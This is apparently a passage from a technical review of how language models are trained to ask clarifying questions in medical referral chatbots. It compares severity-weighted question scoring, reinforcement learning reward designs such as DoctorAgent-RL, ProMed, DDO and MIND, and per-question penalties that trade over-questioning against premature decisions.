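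The turn counts include the questions asked after the recommendation, so they don't show how much the nurse asked before choosing a department. The simulated patient also decided when to end the conversation, so a low count doesn't mean the nurse learned when to stop.

Two features of the training data could teach a model bad habits. The simulated nurse had the correct department in its prompt, so it could recommend that department before the patient had said enough to justify it, and a model that imitates this may learn premature closure. The supervisor also compared the facts collected so far with the full record and told the nurse to fill the gaps, which is useful after the nurse has recommended a department but encourages over-questioning before then. A builder could avoid both problems by hiding the department from the simulated nurse and checking for completeness only after the recommendation.

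Imitation is also limited more generally because a transcript shows what the nurse asked, but not whether the referral would have been the same with one question fewer. *AgentAsk* (2025), a method for software agents that question one another, adds reinforcement learning on the similar grounds that imitation can't teach a model when not to ask.

### Learning from ranked questions

In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose questions by their value to the decision, with larger losses for missing severe diseases. They call their score Expected-Severity-Risk and calculate it as follows.

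1. **Set the losses.** Each disease has a severity weight *w*, from 0 for the mildest to 1 for the most severe. A wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 + 2*w*, where *w* belongs to the disease the patient really has. Missing the mildest disease therefore has a loss of 1 and missing the most severe has a loss of 3. Declining to diagnose has a loss of 0.5.
2. **Calculate the current risk.** A statistical classifier uses the answers so far, *h*, to estimate the probability of each disease *y*. The risk is the expected loss from the best available decision *d*, summing over the diseases:

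   *R*(*h*) = min*ᵈ* Σ *p*(*y* | *h*) · loss(*d*, *y*)

3. **Predict the answer.** The training records show how often patients with each disease give each answer *a* to a question *q*. Again summing over the diseases, the chance of each answer is:

   *P*(*a* | *h*, *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *y*, *q*) · *p*(*y* | *h*)

4. **Score the question.** The score is the expected fall in risk:

   *S*(*q* | *h*) = *R*(*h*) − Σₐ *P*(*a* | *h*, *q*) · *R*(*h* with *a* added)

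5. **Train the language model.** The researchers did this for 17,813 partly finished conversations and trained Qwen3-4B to pick the highest-scoring question in each. The trained model can then choose a question without doing the calculation.

Suppose the mildest disease has a probability of 90% and the most severe has 10%. Diagnosing the mild one has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. If the probabilities are reversed, diagnosing the severe one has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The system stops when its best option is a diagnosis with an expected loss of 0.20 or less, so it would keep asking in the first case and stop in the second.

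For comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the model to choose questions by information gain. Both copies used the same stopping rule and were tested on the same 1,000 simulated patients, 667 of whom had a severe condition. Over three training runs, the severity-trained model missed an average of 4.55% of severe conditions, compared with 6.45% for the information-gain model. Its overall accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 91.2%. The difference in missed severe conditions was statistically significant in two of the three runs.

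Taking consequences into account did not shorten the dialogue. The severity-trained model asked 0.14 more questions per patient, or about seven extra questions for each additional correct diagnosis and 11 for each severe condition it no longer missed. At a penalty of 0.02 each, these questions are easily worthwhile, but the method does not solve over-questioning. The score includes no penalty for asking, so it can be used to pick the best question but not to tell when no question is worth asking. A separate program decided when to stop, and neither model learned to. To teach a model when to stop, a builder could subtract a penalty from each question's score and add "refer now" to the list of choices.

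The severity weights seem to matter more than the switch to decision value. In one training run, a version that treated all wrong diagnoses equally asked 2.51 questions per patient and missed 6.9% of severe conditions. The severity-trained version asked 2.29 and missed 4.35%, while the information-gain version asked 2.16 and missed 6.45%.

The researchers also compared the two ranking methods at the same 2,000 points in conversations. At 11.4% of these points, one question reduced uncertainty more and a different one reduced severity-weighted risk more. Information gain was therefore often an adequate guide to the next question, though the exceptions may include some of the most dangerous cases.

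When both models had to ask the same number of questions, the benefit was much smaller. After 10 questions, the severity-trained model missed 6.30% of severe conditions and the information-gain model missed 6.75%. After 15 questions, the figures were 3.90% and 4.50%. These differences amount to three or four patients, so they could easily be due to chance.

The test covered only nine overlapping conditions from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and the models chose from a fixed list of 50 questions. A real patient could have a condition outside those nine. For referral, the builder would also need to replace the diseases with departments and urgency levels.

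### Rewarding whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model holds many practice conversations and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that earned high rewards. The model can try asking fewer questions and be scored on the result, but a poorly designed reward can teach it to ask more.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train DoctorAgent-RL, which diagnoses patients and recommends treatment. Qwen2.5-7B first imitated 1,000 consultations, then practised on simulated patients with these rewards:

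| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis matches the record | Up to 5 |
| Recommendation matches the record | Up to 5 |
| Patient answers a question normally | +1 |
| Patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| Question breaks the format rules | −2 |
| No diagnosis within the allowed turns | −5 |

The reward includes a point for each answered question, so a perfect diagnosis and recommendation earn 13 points after three answered questions and 19 after nine. It therefore rewards the model for over-questioning as long as the simulated patient keeps answering. A builder who adapts this reward for referral should remove that point.

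Reinforcement learning made the conversations shorter than imitation alone did. The version trained only to imitate consultations used the most turns of those compared, and its average score was 6.5% lower than the full system's. When Feng and colleagues raised the turn limit, the full system's score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so some of its later questions probably added little.

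The researchers gave each practice conversation a random limit of 2 to 10 turns and told the model how many remained. A version trained with a fixed limit kept to that length even when testers changed the limit. Random limits are therefore useful if a chatbot must adapt to different clinics, but they teach it to use the turns available rather than to stop when it has enough information.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, reward both the final answer and the facts that each question brings out:

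reward = α · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + β · (sum of the question scores)

Here α and β set the balance between the two parts. A question's score is the total weight of the new facts it adds to the model's information about the patient. To find the weights, a program adds the facts of a case in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the log-probability of the right answer. This average is the fact's Shapley value, *φ*, a game-theory measure for dividing credit among team members. The Shapley value can give credit to facts that matter only in combination, such as several signs of appendicitis, which one-step reasoning can miss.

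The next step, however, gives useless facts too much credit. The program converts the Shapley values into weights that add up to 1:

weight of fact *i* = exp(*φᵢ*) / Σ exp(*φⱼ*)

These weights are always positive. Suppose a case has ten facts, and one of them raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 90% while the other nine have no effect. The decisive fact gets a weight of 0.29 and the other nine share 0.71. The model would earn more question points for collecting those nine than for finding the decisive one. Giving facts with no effect a weight of zero would solve this.

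Ding and colleagues also identify a problem with a common way of distributing rewards in reinforcement learning, which gives the same credit to every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes in a conversation. An irrelevant question then gets as much credit per token as a decisive one, and a longer question gets more in total. This favours long questions, which take patients more time to read. ProMed instead gives each question its own reward. Every token in the question still receives that reward, however, so a long question may keep some of its advantage.

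The trained model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on Chinese medical exam questions. To test whether it asked follow-up questions when appropriate, they gave it general conversational questions, some of which were ambiguous. The last column shows how much more often each version asked a follow-up when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear.

| Version | Decides too soon | Asks needlessly | Difference in points |
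|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% | 51.9% | 8.3 |
| ProMed | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 22.8% | 69.1% | 8.2 |
| Trained on pairs of right and wrong conversations | 6.6% | 90.9% | 2.6 |

ProMed became somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, but it also asked more often about both. Ding and colleagues consider this caution desirable in high-stakes settings. But when only one question in ten is ambiguous, the trained model is better only if a premature decision is at least 6.4 times as bad as a needless question.

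### Using a smaller model to steer the questions

A language model can ask almost anything, so choosing a good question is hard. In *DDO*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to suggest several symptoms to ask about. A language model then picks one or requests new suggestions. In a test with five possible diseases, the system with Qwen2.5-7B was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 84.6% when the small network alone chose the questions and 77.7% when the language model alone did.

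The small network could end the conversation at any turn, but the system nearly always used all ten. The table compares its best version with HAIformer, a 2024 system that doesn't use a large language model.

| Possible diseases | DDO accuracy | DDO turns | HAIformer accuracy | HAIformer turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2% | 10.0 | 88.5% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 80.3% | 9.8 | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| 27 | 68.6% | 10.0 | 70.9% | 3.4 |

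With five diseases, DDO asked roughly 146 more questions than HAIformer for each extra correct diagnosis. With 12 and 27 diseases, DDO asked more questions than HAIformer and was less accurate.

DDO's reward may partly explain this, because it has no fixed penalty for asking. It also adds points if the patient has the symptom asked about and deducts points if they don't, although a "no" can be just as useful. Red-flag questions usually get a "no", so this part of the reward would discourage the questions that matter most for safety. Other parts, such as points for moving the true disease up the ranking, may partly offset this.

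*DongYuan* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for digestive complaints in combined Chinese and Western medicine. A small model suggests five symptoms from a list of 83, and the main language model chooses between those and a question of its own. With these suggestions, the system asked about 68.8% of the important symptoms, compared with 60.8% without them (the count printed beside the lower figure would give 54.7%). It needed about 2.7 turns per relevant symptom instead of 2.9. These figures measure coverage, so they don't show whether the additional symptoms improved the diagnosis.

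The small model learned partly by imitating doctors and partly from a reward that the researchers call information gain. This reward is higher when doctors' next question after a given symptom is easy to predict, which isn't the same as learning more about the patient. Returning to an earlier symptom also earns 1.5 times the usual reward, unless it was the last one asked about. The small model receives only the symptoms already asked about, not the patient's answers. A builder of a referral chatbot could keep the two-model design but train the small model on the patient's answers and rank questions by their decision value for choosing a department.

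*MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more promising reward for psychiatric interviews. The model keeps a list of unresolved diagnostic checks and is rewarded for each turn that shortens it. If its next question is repetitive or too general, the system makes it try again. In one set of simulated interviews, its diagnoses were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% for DoctorAgent-RL and 60.0% for DDO. A referral chatbot could limit the list to checks that might change the department or urgency, and stop asking questions when the list is empty.

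### Better questions, but too few of them

A model can learn to ask good questions without learning when to stop. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask clarifying questions for image generation. They removed between 1 and 15 details from descriptions of photographs, and the model had to recover them by questioning a simulated user. During training, it could ask one question per missing detail, and its reward was the share of details it recovered.

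With that number of questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% before training. Training made no clear difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions. When the model could decide when to stop, with up to twice as many questions available, it asked 1.9 fewer on average. With this freedom, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower across the trained models and simulated users. Training had never included the choice of when to stop, which probably explains much of the problem.

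The researchers trained another version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This gave no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. When the models could also choose when to stop, the figures were 57.7% and 61.9%.

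The simulated impatience followed a fixed formula that did not depend on the quality of the questions. Real people seemed to behave differently. In a study with 76 participants, who could stop whenever they liked, people answered 2.8 questions per image with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained model's images matched the targets better. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The number of questions fell by 43%, but the time per image fell by only 18%, from 534 to 440 seconds, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer.

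Training can also make a model better at choosing when to ask without improving its questions. Li, Wu and Meng, who tested prompts on questions about financial tables, reward the two skills separately. Without the reward for asking at the right time, their model asked less often and about twice as many of its attempts failed, often because it wrote the user's answer itself. Without the reward for useful questions, it still distinguished ambiguous queries from clear ones but gave worse answers after asking. With neither reward, it asked about 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones.

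### Choosing a penalty for each question

The simplest way to discourage over-questioning in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty, *c*, for each question:

reward = (1 if the referral is right, otherwise 0) − *c* · (number of questions)

If the penalty is too high, the model will learn to decide too soon. In the sore throat example, the breathlessness question has a decision value of 0.17, so any penalty above that would teach the model to refer everyone to ENT immediately.

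Even a penalty of 0.02 is too high for some red-flag questions if the reward treats all wrong referrals equally. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-hundred emergency, asking everyone the perfect red-flag question prevents one wrong referral per 100 patients. This adds 0.01 to the average reward, but the penalty deducts 0.02. The model will learn to skip the question, even though it was well worth asking when a missed emergency counted as a larger loss. A builder should add severity weights to the reward before adding a penalty, or exempt red-flag questions from the penalty.

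A reasonable penalty could also make a model stop asking questions early in training, before it learns to use the answers. A model that doesn't yet interpret answers well gains little from asking but still incurs the penalty. Starting with no penalty and raising it gradually might help, though none of these studies tests this.

Separate runs of the same training can also produce different habits. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what a reference in a dialogue meant. Before training, it asked needlessly in 51.9% of clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of ambiguous ones. In one reinforcement learning run, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of that run, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Builders should therefore repeat the training before concluding that a penalty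 works.

Some rewards discourage questions less bluntly. *AgentAsk* penalizes only the questions after the first, with a penalty proportional to max(*n* − 1, 0) after *n* questions. For referral, the first question could be the combined message about red flags. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards good questioning behaviour only when the final answer is right, so a model can't earn that reward by giving a quick wrong answer.

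*Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for declining to answer questions that the model could have answered. With no penalty, the model declined far too often. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 reduced needless refusals and improved accuracy, while the model still did well on unanswerable questions. The effect wasn't proportional to the penalty, which makes it hard to predict, so a builder needs to test several values.

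For each value, the builder should measure both needless questions and premature decisions. The table gives an invented example in which 200 of every 1,000 patients have left out something that matters. As before, the loss is 0.02 for a needless question and 0.15 for a premature decision. For simplicity, no patient gets more than one needless question.

| Penalty in training | Asks needlessly | Decides too soon | Total loss per 1,000 patients |
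|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4% | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 35% | 8% | 8.0 |
| 0.02 | 22% | 18% | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 45% | 14.3 |

The best penalty here is 0.01, even though a needless question has a loss of 0.02. A builder who only counted errors would choose 0.05, which produces the fewest errors but the highest loss. If half the patients had left out something important, the best choice would be no penalty, with a loss of 9.0 compared with 9.5 for a penalty of 0.01.

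The builder should reject any version that misses more red flags than the untrained model, whatever its total loss. The builder should then run a final test of the remaining versions on new cases with a different simulated patient, because a model can adapt to the particular simulated patient used in training.
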